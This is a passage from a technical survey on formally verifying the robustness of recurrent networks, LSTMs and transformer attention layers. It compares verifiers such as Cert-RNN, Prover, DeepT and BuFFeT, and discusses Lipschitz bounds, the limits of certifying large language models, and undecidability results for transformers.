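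Loose bounds at early steps can also make the verifier relax later neurons unnecessarily. Consider a later neuron whose true range is −0.02 to −0.005. It is always off, so it needs no relaxation. If slack from an earlier step raises its computed upper limit by 0.028, the computed interval crosses zero and the verifier adds a gap of 0.011. In a long sequence this can happen at many neurons, and the final bounds may become too wide to prove anything about a network that is robust.

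Ryou and colleagues measured the effect by cutting pictures of handwritten digits into seven slices and feeding them to an LSTM one at a time. They let one slice change and searched for the largest radius that each of three verifiers could certify. All three verifiers certified smaller radii for early slices than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, which passes through every later step when the first slice changes.

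A certified radius therefore depends on both the model's sensitivity and the looseness of the verifier's bounds. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating the word with the smallest certified radius as the most sensitive in a sentence, and reports that the resulting choices agree with human judgement. However, an early word may appear sensitive partly because the verifier has to carry its error through more steps.

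### Splitting a neuron at zero

In Lin and Hong's example, the true class has a lower bound of 0.18 and the strongest competing class has an upper bound of 0.21, so the margin test fails. The verifier then splits the early neuron's pre-activation interval at zero and checks two cases, one from −0.04 to 0 and the other from 0 to 0.09. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation.

| | Lower bound, true class | Upper bound, strongest rival | Result |
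|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | inconclusive |
| Early neuron at or above zero | 0.23 | 0.19 | proved |
| Early neuron at or below zero | 0.27 | 0.17 | proved |

Every permitted input falls into at least one of the two cases, so the two proofs together certify the original claim. The neuron at step 2 still crosses zero, but the verifier does not have to split it. Lin and Hong assumed these bounds for illustration and did not measure them on a trained network.

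If two cases are not enough, each can be split again, but the number of cases may double every time. Lin and Hong therefore choose which neurons to split by using SHAP to estimate how much each one contributes to the score of the true class. They keep the five highest-ranked neurons that cross zero and split them in order of time, so that an early split tightens the bounds of all later steps. For $\tanh$, where no split removes the error completely, the method can instead search for the split point that leaves the smallest area between the lines.

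Their main experiments used simple recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units and either ReLU or $\tanh$. The datasets were CIFAR10 photographs cut into 8 to 32 steps and handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen movements. For the first 50 samples of each dataset, they raised the radius, measured as Euclidean distance at every step, from 0.005 towards 0.1 in increments of 0.001. When the plain bounds first failed, they tried at most 31 splits at that radius.

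On the photographs, splitting turned 63% of the failures into proofs at 8 steps and 26% at 32 steps, for the networks with up to 64 hidden units. On the pen movements, the share across all widths fell from 30% at 30 steps to 14% at 45. With 128 hidden units and 45 steps, splitting turned only 7 of 100 failures into proofs. The number of splits was limited, while the number of loose neurons grew with length and width.

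The refined method was tested on each sample at the radius where the plain method failed, which may be much smaller for one sample than for another, so these percentages are not the share of inputs verified at a fixed radius. For a sample that had already passed at some radii, success shows only that the certified radius grew by at least one increment of 0.001. The refined method was slower than the plain one in every configuration, especially for $\tanh$, because each case needs new lines and a new pass through the remaining steps.

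### Products of uncertain quantities

An LSTM is harder to bound than these simple networks because its gates multiply. In addition to the hidden state $h_t$, it carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t) \odot c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t) \odot \tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t) \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$ are linear in $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each hidden unit therefore involves three products per step, and both factors in each product depend on the perturbed inputs.

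A single activation function is a curve, which two lines can enclose. A product of two varying quantities is a curved surface over a rectangle, and the verifier has to enclose it between two planes. Suppose a gate $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the content $q$ lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the product between −0.8 and 0.8, but then any connection with $q$ is gone. Two planes preserve it:

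$$0.5\,q - 0.3 \;\le\; p\,q \;\le\; 0.5\,q + 0.3$$

The extreme values are the same, but if a later operation subtracts $0.5\,q$, the bounds tighten to ±0.3. With intervals they would widen to ±1.3.

According to Ryou and colleagues, POPQORN looks for such planes by running a gradient-based search for every operation in the network, which is slow and is not guaranteed to find the best planes.

Cert-RNN, by Du and colleagues, replaces the search with formulas. It represents the possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre plus multiples of error terms that each range from −1 to 1. Several neurons can share an error term, so the representation keeps their common dependence on the input. In the gate example, the product becomes $0.5\,q + 0.3\,e$, where $e$ is a new error term.

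That example uses their coarse rule, which approximates the activation functions and the multiplication separately, adding an error for each. Their finer rule encloses $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ in one step, with nine cases that depend on the signs and sizes of the limits. It has three cases for $\sigma(x)\,y$.

The worked example in *Cert-RNN* mistakenly omits the midpoint between the two enclosing lines, so the printed range for the winning score, 0.99 to 1.37, excludes the unperturbed input's score of about 2.0. With the midpoint included, the winning score ranges from 1.76 to 2.14 and the losing score is at most 0, so the example's conclusion still holds.

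Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on 1,000 correctly classified inputs per model, changing one frame at a time. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units on handwritten digits, the average certified radius was 0.0187 with Cert-RNN and 0.0152 with POPQORN. Cert-RNN took 2.7 minutes and POPQORN took 46.8, which makes Cert-RNN about 18 times faster, although the paper's text says 23. In the deepest setting, the radii were nearly equal, at 0.0056 and 0.0054. On simple recurrent networks for the same task, Cert-RNN gave larger radii but took several times longer than POPQORN.

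Verification took much longer on text. For malicious web addresses averaging 48 characters, it took about four hours for the simple network and nearly seven days for the LSTM, both with 32 hidden units. POPQORN has no reported result for the LSTM. The perturbations in these text experiments were confined to balls around embeddings, so the certificates provide little evidence of robustness to actual edits to the text.

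### Choosing planes for the final margin

The tightest plane for each product is not always best for the whole network, because a plane that is slightly looser in one place may cancel an error elsewhere. Ryou and colleagues based their verifier, Prover, on this observation.

For each product, Prover samples 100 points and solves a small linear program to find a plane that fits closely under the surface at those points. The plane might still rise above the surface between them, so Prover computes the exact largest violation, which can occur only at a corner or where the relevant derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount. The same procedure gives an upper plane.

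Prover then repeats the sampling on four triangular parts of the rectangle, which yields five sound planes for each side. Any weighted average of sound planes is also sound if the weights are non-negative and add up to one, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the final margin while keeping the proof sound. For a single LSTM cell with one input between −1.2 and 1.2, the tightest planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, which is too low to prove robustness. The adjusted averages raised the bound to 0.01, which is enough to prove it.

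On the digits cut into seven slices, both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN. For a change in the first slice, POPQORN needed 2,160 seconds per picture, Prover with fixed planes 65, and Prover with adjusted planes 348. This comparison covered only ten pictures. A larger test used 100 correctly classified pictures for each model and allowed every pixel to change by 0.01:

| Slices | Hidden units per layer | LSTM layers | Certified, fixed planes | Certified, adjusted planes | Seconds, adjusted planes |
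|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Going from four slices to seven lowered the certified share from 91% to 63%, with the same images and permitted noise. Quadrupling the number of hidden units did not cause a similar drop. Adjusting the planes helped most in the deeper networks. Ryou and colleagues suspect that the additional weights give the optimiser more ways to reach a proof.

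They also verified speech classifiers together with the preprocessing that turns the sound wave into frequency features. For a spoken-digit classifier with two layers of 32 units, the fixed-plane version certified 86% of recordings against noise at −90 decibels and 70% at −80. The recordings averaged 14.7 frames. When intervals replaced the linear bounds in the preprocessing, these shares dropped to 61% and 20%. For a second classifier, which distinguished 35 words with two layers of 50 units, the adjusted version certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100.

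These noise levels, measured relative to the loudest point of the recording, are extremely low. At −100 decibels, each sample may change by up to one part in 100,000 of the peak, which is smaller than a single rounding step in ordinary 16-bit audio, about one part in 33,000 of full scale. The experiment shows that software can carry a proof through a whole speech pipeline, but it gives no assurance about audible noise.

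*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends the search over cases to arbitrary nonlinear operations, including the products in LSTMs, and takes split points from a table computed in advance. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2023 and 2024. Lin and Hong also tried their splits on small LSTMs with 4 to 32 hidden units. This resolved 64% of the failures at two steps but only 21% at seven, because each step adds relaxations for all the gates. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) continues the work on closer enclosures.

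### Bounding sensitivity instead of scores

The methods so far give a verdict for one input at a time. A Lipschitz constant describes the sensitivity of the network everywhere. It is a number $L$ such that, for any two input sequences and any two starting states,

$$\|\Delta y_T\|_2 \;\le\; L \,\big\| (\Delta x_1, \dots, \Delta x_T, \Delta h_0) \big\|_2$$

If the network has a Lipschitz constant of $L = 2$, an input change with a Euclidean norm of 0.05 changes the output by at most 0.1. The norm covers the whole sequence, so small errors add up. With three sensors and an error of 0.01 in each reading, the norm reaches 0.17 after 100 steps.

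Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on $L$ with a method they call RNN-SDP. They unroll the network and use one fact about $\tanh$, which is that the slope between any two of its points lies between 0 and 1. For each neuron at each step, this means

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0$$

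A solver chooses a non-negative weight for each such inequality to find the smallest $L^2$ for which the weighted inequalities together imply the Lipschitz bound. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that can be solved efficiently. With three inputs, $n$ hidden units and 100 steps, the matrix has $300 + 101n$ rows.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, then bounded the ratio of change in the last output to change in the input for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To check how loose the bounds were, they searched by gradient ascent for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio. The certified bound was less than 1% above the largest ratio found at one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. The bounds could be tighter than these figures suggest, since the search may have missed the worst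 pair. Ten million random pairs produced much lower ratios than the search did, especially for longer sequences, so random testing could make a network look safer than it is.

This bound includes errors in the starting state $h_0$, unlike a certificate that assumes that state is fixed. These errors mattered most in short sequences, where the network has little time to recover from them, so they are relevant to controllers that reset their model at every decision. Covering every output, not just the last, requires a separate program for each sequence length up to 100.

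The good result at 100 steps depends on how the networks were trained. Training continued until the norm of the recurrent weight matrix was below 1, so each step shrinks differences between states. For the earlier model with a single-number state and $a = 1.05$, the true Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, so no verifier could certify a small one.

### Distance from deployed models

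Ryou and colleagues used the widest LSTM in these experiments. It has four layers of 256 units and recognises six human activities from at most six seconds of motion data. They certified more inputs with the adjusted planes than with the fixed ones at every noise level. The tank experiment has the longest sequences, at 100 steps, and its networks have a single recurrent layer and no gates.

Even the illustrative keyword detector is outside this range. Its 300 frames are about twenty times the average length of the spoken digits. Its noise budget of 0.002, or −54 decibels for a recording at full volume, is 200 times the amplitude at which Prover certified fewer than half of the 35-word recordings.

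A large language model has far more products to bound than the four-layer LSTM, which contains 3,072 gate products per step. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, a single Mamba layer multiplies each of its 2.1 million state values by an input-dependent factor at every token, and the context can hold a million tokens. A verifier for the complete model would also have to bound the products inside its attention layers.

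## Verifying attention layers

The verifiers for recurrent networks place linear bounds on each nonlinear operation and carry these bounds to the class scores. The same approach works for attention layers, although their operations are harder to bound. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first such verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, and several later methods improve on one of its steps.

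### Why attention is harder than a ReLU layer

A ReLU neuron applies a fixed piecewise-linear function to one uncertain number. In an attention layer, an uncertain input makes both the queries and the keys uncertain, and the layer multiplies them together. Softmax then makes each weight depend on all the scores in its row, so changing one score shifts every weight in that row. The layer then multiplies these uncertain weights by the values, which are also uncertain.

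The number of products in an attention layer grows with the square of the text length. For 32 tokens and a total width of 256, the scores require 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 products, and the weighted averages require the same number. An LSTM layer of the same width requires 24,576 gate products for the same text. If the text becomes ten times as long, the count rises tenfold for the LSTM and a hundredfold for attention.

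Uncertainty also spreads quickly. Suppose only one word of a sentence may change. In the first layer, the query and key are both uncertain only in that word's score with itself. But in a model that reads the whole sentence at once, every position attends to the changed word, so all positions are uncertain after one layer. From the second layer on, the query and key are both uncertain in every score.

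Backward substitution gave the tightest bounds for recurrent networks, but it is slow in attention layers because it needs separate coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore use it only between attention layers. Inside an attention layer they work forwards, writing the bounds as linear functions of the few words that may change. On a small classifier of Yelp reviews, this combination certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Using backward substitution throughout took 140 seconds and raised the radius only to 0.947. Working forwards throughout reduced the time to 12 seconds, but the radius fell to 0.599.

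### Planes above and below a product

Let a query coordinate $q$ lie between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and a key coordinate $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. The differences $q - q_L$, $q_U - q$, $k - k_L$ and $k_U - k$ are then never negative, and neither are their products. Multiplying out $(q - q_L)(k_U - k) \ge 0$, for example, gives an upper bound on $qk$. The four possible combinations give two planes above the product and two below:

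$$
\begin{aligned}
(q - q_L)(k_U - k) \ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; qk \le U_1 = k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U\\
(q_U - q)(k - k_L) \ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; qk \le U_2 = k_L\, q + q_U\, k - q_U k_L\\
(q - q_L)(k - k_L) \ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; qk \ge L_1 = k_L\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_L\\
(q_U - q)(k_U - k) \ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; qk \ge L_2 = k_U\, q + q_U\, k - q_U k_U
\end{aligned}
$$

Shi and colleagues always use $L_1$ and $U_1$. These are exact where $q$ is at its lower limit, while $L_2$ and $U_2$ are exact where $q$ is at its upper limit. The case $q \in [1, 2]$ and $k \in [-1, 1]$ shows the difference:

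| Pair | Bounds on $qk$ | At $q=1$, $k=0$ | At $q=2$, $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $-q + k + 1$ and $q + k - 1$ | 0 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Second | $q + 2k - 2$ and $-q + 2k + 2$ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 0 |

The true product is 0 at both points. Neither pair is better overall, because each plane's average distance from the product is a quarter of the box's area, or 0.5 here. Which pair helps more depends on how later layers use the result.

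Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the pairs in a method called BuFFeT. The smaller of $U_1$ and $U_2$ is a tighter upper bound than either alone, but it is a bent surface, and carrying both pieces of every such surface through the network would take exponential time. They therefore write the minimum with a ReLU:

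$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \max(0,\, U_1 - U_2)$$

Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below $\max(0, z)$. Putting such a line in place of the ReLU gives a single plane that is still a valid upper bound:

$$U = (1 - \alpha)\, U_1 + \alpha\, U_2$$

The lower bounds combine in the same way. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the planes of Shi and colleagues, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the second pair. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $1.5k - 0.5$ and $1.5k + 0.5$, which are off by 0.5 at both points in the table. The planes around the LSTM gate in the previous section were also an equal mixture.

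One version of BuFFeT selects $\alpha$ by a rule from ReLU verification, which sets $\alpha$ to 0 if the range of $U_1 - U_2$ extends further below zero than above, and to 1 in the opposite case. With the formulas printed in the paper, the range is always symmetric about zero. In the example, $U_1 - U_2 = 2q - k - 3$ runs from −2 to 2, so the printed rule doesn't determine which pair to use. Since BuFFeT's reported results differ from those of the first pair, the program presumably computes the range in another way or settles ties in favour of the second pair.

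The other version adjusts every $\alpha$ by gradient descent, as Prover does with its planes for LSTMs, and stops once the lower bound on the final margin is positive.

### Enclosing softmax

Shi and colleagues bound softmax one operation at a time. They enclose each exponential between a tangent line below and a chord above, add up the bounds, enclose the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply. Each step adds error. The resulting bounds can also include weights that do not add up to one, which softmax never produces.

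DeepT, the verifier that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), improves both points. It uses the equivalent form

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{s_j - s_1}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$ and $p_1$ is the weight of position 1. This form needs no final multiplication. DeepT also enforces the condition that the weights add up to one.

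Like Cert-RNN, DeepT represents the possible values by a zonotope. Ordinary error terms vary independently, so they describe a box well but a Euclidean ball poorly. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes add error terms whose joint norm is bounded, so they can represent a Euclidean ball around an embedding exactly. Every nonlinear operation creates new error terms, so DeepT regularly merges some to keep the number manageable.

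Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, first derive curved bounds on the whole function and replace them by planes only at the end. One set keeps the split into exponentials and a reciprocal. The other starts from the logarithm of the weight, which is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For two positions whose scores differ by something between −2 and 2, their formulas give the following bounds at equal scores, where the true weight is 0.5:

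| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limits over the whole range | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear bounds at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved bounds, exponentials and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved bounds, logarithm of a sum | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The step-by-step upper bound is worse here than a constant. A verifier that propagates only linear bounds can replace a curved bound with its tangent plane at the middle of the range. The plane matches the value in the table at that point and becomes looser away from it.

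Wei and colleagues tested these tangent planes on three adversarially trained networks that classify handwritten digits with an attention layer. For the middle-sized network and a change of up to 5/256 per pixel, the certified share of 500 test images rose from 30.0% with the step-by-step bounds to 71.6% with the best new bounds. For the largest network and a change of up to 6/256, it rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points, and the best new bounds certified 28.2% of the reviews at the largest perturbation. Most of the looseness in the transformer's bounds probably came from operations other than softmax.

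Another option is to replace softmax. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, verify transformers that use sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. Scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 give a threshold of 0.3 and weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, a solver can represent it exactly with yes-or-no variables. The products remain as quadratic constraints, and the solver searches for the smallest input change that alters the prediction.

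Liao and colleagues applied this to a lane departure warning system, which predicts from recent driving data whether and when a car will leave its lane. The transformers tended to be less robust than feedforward networks of similar size, although generally more accurate. Unlike a comparison of certified lower bounds, this result does not depend on how loose the relaxation is for each architecture. The finding covers only small models on one task, and a certificate for a sparsemax model does not carry over to the softmax model it imitates.

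### Certified radii for text classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four attention heads and an attention width of 256. They let the embedding of one word move within a ball and searched for the largest radius that they could certify. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. The table gives average Euclidean distances for ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words from each dataset, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences:

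| Layers | Yelp, certified radius | Yelp, nearest label-changing word | SST, certified radius | SST, nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The distance to a word that changes the label stays nearly constant with depth, while the certified radius for Yelp falls by 85% from one layer to three. Some of the gap between the two measures may be real, because a point that corresponds to no word could change the label at a smaller distance. But the pattern suggests that the bounds loosen much faster than the models lose robustness. Plain interval arithmetic gives far looser bounds, with an average radius of $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for the three-layer Yelp model. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify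 tightly.

Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with this method on ten models, using 140 verification tasks per model. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, a width of 512 and eight heads. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model based on BERT. Only one word could change in each task, and the radius limited the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates.

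With one layer, the three methods performed similarly. With six layers, the rule-based version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. These are the best cases; the rule-based version did worse than the baseline on some tasks, and the optimised version on one.

The optimised version was much slower, since each step of the search costs about as much as a complete run of the baseline:

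| Model (SST data) | Baseline | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Part of this computation is avoidable because the search starts from random values of $\alpha$. In one example, it needed about 600 steps just to reach the baseline's margin. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's planes in future, which would also guard against a worse result.

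Because of the embedding gap, a larger radius does not necessarily cover more sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining BuFFeT with the boxes of Casadio and colleagues. The standard models in both studies also use a simplified layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates but omits the usual division by their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues found that omitting the division made the bounds tighter with little effect on accuracy, but the certified networks are then not quite ordinary transformers.

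### What makes a certificate loose

If a verifier fails to certify a model, either the model is fragile or the verifier's bounds are too wide. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, distinguishes these cases for one linear measurement of a single attention head's output, such as the head's contribution to the difference between two output scores.

Softmax turns out not to be the main obstacle. If each score can vary freely within an interval and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case. The problem also remains tractable if the query is fixed and the keys vary. Let $s_j$ be the score of key $j$ and $h_j$ its value along the chosen measurement. The output exceeds a trial number $\lambda$ exactly when

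$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one key, so a program can maximise the terms separately and adjust $\lambda$ until the sum of the maxima is zero. For example, suppose one key has a score and value of 0, and another has score $u$ and value $1 - u$, where $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For $\lambda = 0.5$ the largest sum is 0.11, so the output can exceed 0.5. For $\lambda = 0.6$ it is −0.05, so the output cannot exceed 0.6. Continuing the search gives a worst-case output of 0.566.

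A method that bounds the weight and the value separately would multiply the highest weight, 0.62, by the highest value, 1.5, to get an upper bound of 0.93. No input produces both maxima, because raising the key's score lowers its value. Ataei shows that such a method's error shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation, so it can remain a fixed fraction of the actual change in the output, however small the perturbation is.

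The calculation also handles lists of word substitutions when the query varies, by trying each candidate query in turn. For the earlier example of ten words with five options each, this means computing roughly 250 scores instead of checking 9.8 million sentences. The shortcut applies to one head whose inputs each depend on one word, as in the first layer. In later layers, every input mixes several words, so the options are no longer independent.

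Ataei proves that computing the worst case becomes NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query and a key both vary within boxes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range once the score between the two tokens can change by an amount between 1.12 and 2. These results concern the hardest heads, so particular trained heads may be much easier.

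Ataei's certificate for this case tracks the products of attention weights and token changes, which links where the head attends to what it reads there. It collects these products in a matrix and imposes a condition that the matrix of any actual input satisfies, much as RNN-SDP does for recurrent networks. Its lower bound on the exponential is exact, and its upper bound is a chord. Halving a small perturbation roughly halves the change in the output but cuts the certificate's error to about a quarter.

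The test model was GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Every token vector that a head reads could move by a given percentage of its length:

| Permitted change | Median error of the certificate | Cases with an error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 24% |

Errors are measured relative to how far the output can move. The first two rows cover heads reading five tokens, and the last two also include heads reading nine and thirteen. At a change of 1%, the limits on an attention weight could differ by a factor of about 14, so even small changes left the head's attention very uncertain. For one prompt, splitting the score ranges into cases reduced the remaining error at 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%, using 24 solver runs per head. The certificate was tighter than the standard linear methods on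 every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20, but solving it once took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen.

These numbers are for individual heads with perturbations placed after layer normalisation, and are not certificates for GPT-2 as a whole. Ataei's analysis of normalisation shows why extending them to the whole model is difficult. If a token vector with 768 coordinates may move by a total Euclidean distance $\rho$, any single coordinate can change by nearly $\rho$, but they cannot all do so together. A verifier that bounds each square separately ignores this limit, and its bound for the quadratic part of the variance is 767 times too large. Choosing better slopes, as BuFFeT does for products, cannot remove this error.

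### How sensitive attention can be

A Lipschitz constant, as RNN-SDP computes for recurrent networks, would bound the sensitivity of a layer for all inputs at once. Softmax has a small one. Ataei proves that if $\Delta s$ is the change in the scores and $\Delta a$ the change in the weights, then

$$\|\Delta a\|_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_j \Delta s_j - \min_j \Delta s_j\big)$$

If no attention score changes by more than 0.1, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most 0.1, however long the text is.

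The complete attention layer has no such constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih showed in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021). A small case is enough to see why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and take the tokens $R$, $-R$ and $x$. The output at the third position is

$$y(x) = \frac{R\,e^{xR} - R\,e^{-xR} + x\,e^{x^2}}{e^{xR} + e^{-xR} + e^{x^2}}$$

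and its slope at $x = 0$ is $(2R^2 + 1)/3$. For $R = 10$ the slope is 67, and for $R = 100$ it is 6,667. Since $R$ can be arbitrarily large, no number bounds the slope for all inputs. A useful sensitivity claim for attention therefore has to state how large the token vectors can be.

If the tokens are bounded, attention has a Lipschitz constant, but it can depend on the length of the text. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens, and that this growth occurs at reasonable lengths. It can grow because many positions can attend to the same token. If changing one token moves each of $n$ outputs by a distance $\delta$, the Euclidean norm of the whole change is $\delta\sqrt{n}$, which is $100\,\delta$ for 10,000 tokens.

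This happens only if the changed token keeps a substantial weight at most positions. As the earlier calculation showed, holding half of the weight requires a score advantage of $\ln(n-1)$. Bounded tokens can have only a limited advantage, so for very long texts the bound of Castin and colleagues no longer depends on $n$. The growth also applies to all outputs taken together, so a classifier that reads only the last position may be much less sensitive than the whole-layer constant suggests.

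### Proofs about a whole task

Local certificates cover the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, but for very small models a proof can cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that return the largest number in a short list.

The simplest way to prove how well a model finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, this takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each additional list position multiplies the number of runs by 64. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the model works. In this model, the attention layer gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the number that receives the most weight. The proof must therefore bound how much weight the smaller numbers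 can receive and how large the copying error can be.

Gross and colleagues compared many such proofs on models from different training runs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy, but a more faithful explanation of the model improved the guarantee. The main obstacle was the small part of the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to assume the worst case for each unexplained piece, and the resulting errors add up. Larger models have more such pieces, and most language tasks also lack a formula for the correct answer, which a proof about accuracy would need.

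### What this means for large language models

None of these methods can certify a complete large language model. The largest standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified have six layers and a width of 512, and each certificate covers small changes to the embedding of one word. Shi and colleagues found that the certified radius for Yelp reviews was 48% of the distance to a harmful word in a one-layer model and 7% in a three-layer model. With better planes, the radius still shrinks as layers are added, but more slowly.

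Long contexts also make verification harder, because each pair of positions needs its own products in every attention head. A sentence of 32 words has about a thousand pairs, while a context of a million tokens has about 500 billion, even if the model only reads from left to right. Hybrid models also need bounds on their recurrent layers, so a verifier for them would have to handle errors that build up over time as well as with depth.

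The property being verified would also have to change. The certificates described here concern a single label for a fixed number of tokens. A language model writes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the next input, and the same question may have many acceptable answers. Even a perfect verifier for the first output token would not show that the complete answer is safe or correct.

For now, formal certification is realistic for a small attention model with short, numeric inputs, such as the lane departure warning. A claim that a large language model is "certified" needs checking, because the proof may cover only a single attention head or a small classifier attached to the model, or may give only a statistical guarantee about random changes to the input.

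## Guarantees for sequences of any length

The certificates for recurrent and attention layers in the previous two sections apply only to inputs whose length is fixed in advance. A keyword detector that runs all day needs a proof that covers inputs of any length. For many classes of model, no program can always find either such a proof or a counterexample. The available methods therefore work on only some networks, unless the designer builds the network to be easy to analyse.

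### What a program can decide

Most of the theory concerns satisfiability, which asks whether some input sequence, of any length, makes the model output "yes". Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, chose this question because practical verification tasks contain it. Suppose a filter should accept a message only if every key has a value after it. A verifier must then search for an accepted message that breaks the rule, which is in general at least as hard as searching for any accepted message.

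A problem is undecidable if no program can always finish with the correct answer, although individual cases may be easy. Decidable problems are grouped into classes by the resources they need. NP problems have solutions that are short and quick to check, while NEXPTIME problems may have exponentially long solutions. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, while EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other in it. It has been proven that no polynomial-time method solves the complete problems for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE.

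Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for an expressive class of transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one answer. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. Given some types of tile and rules about which types may be neighbours, the task is to fill a triangle with rows of one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. No program can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution. When a filled triangle is written as a text, row by row, the tile at position 2 has its neighbour in the next row at position 4, and the tile at position 4 has its neighbour at position 7. A small transformer can compute each tile's row from its position, attend to the neighbours and check the rules. It accepts exactly the correct solutions, so a program that decided satisfiability would also decide whether each puzzle has a solution.

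The construction needs position codes that include a running sum, and hardmax attention, which divides all the weight among the highest-scoring positions. It still works if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text length. Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports a later proof that verification is undecidable for softmax too, if the precision is finite but has no upper limit. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they write intermediate text before they answer, so no program can decide in general whether such a model ever finishes.

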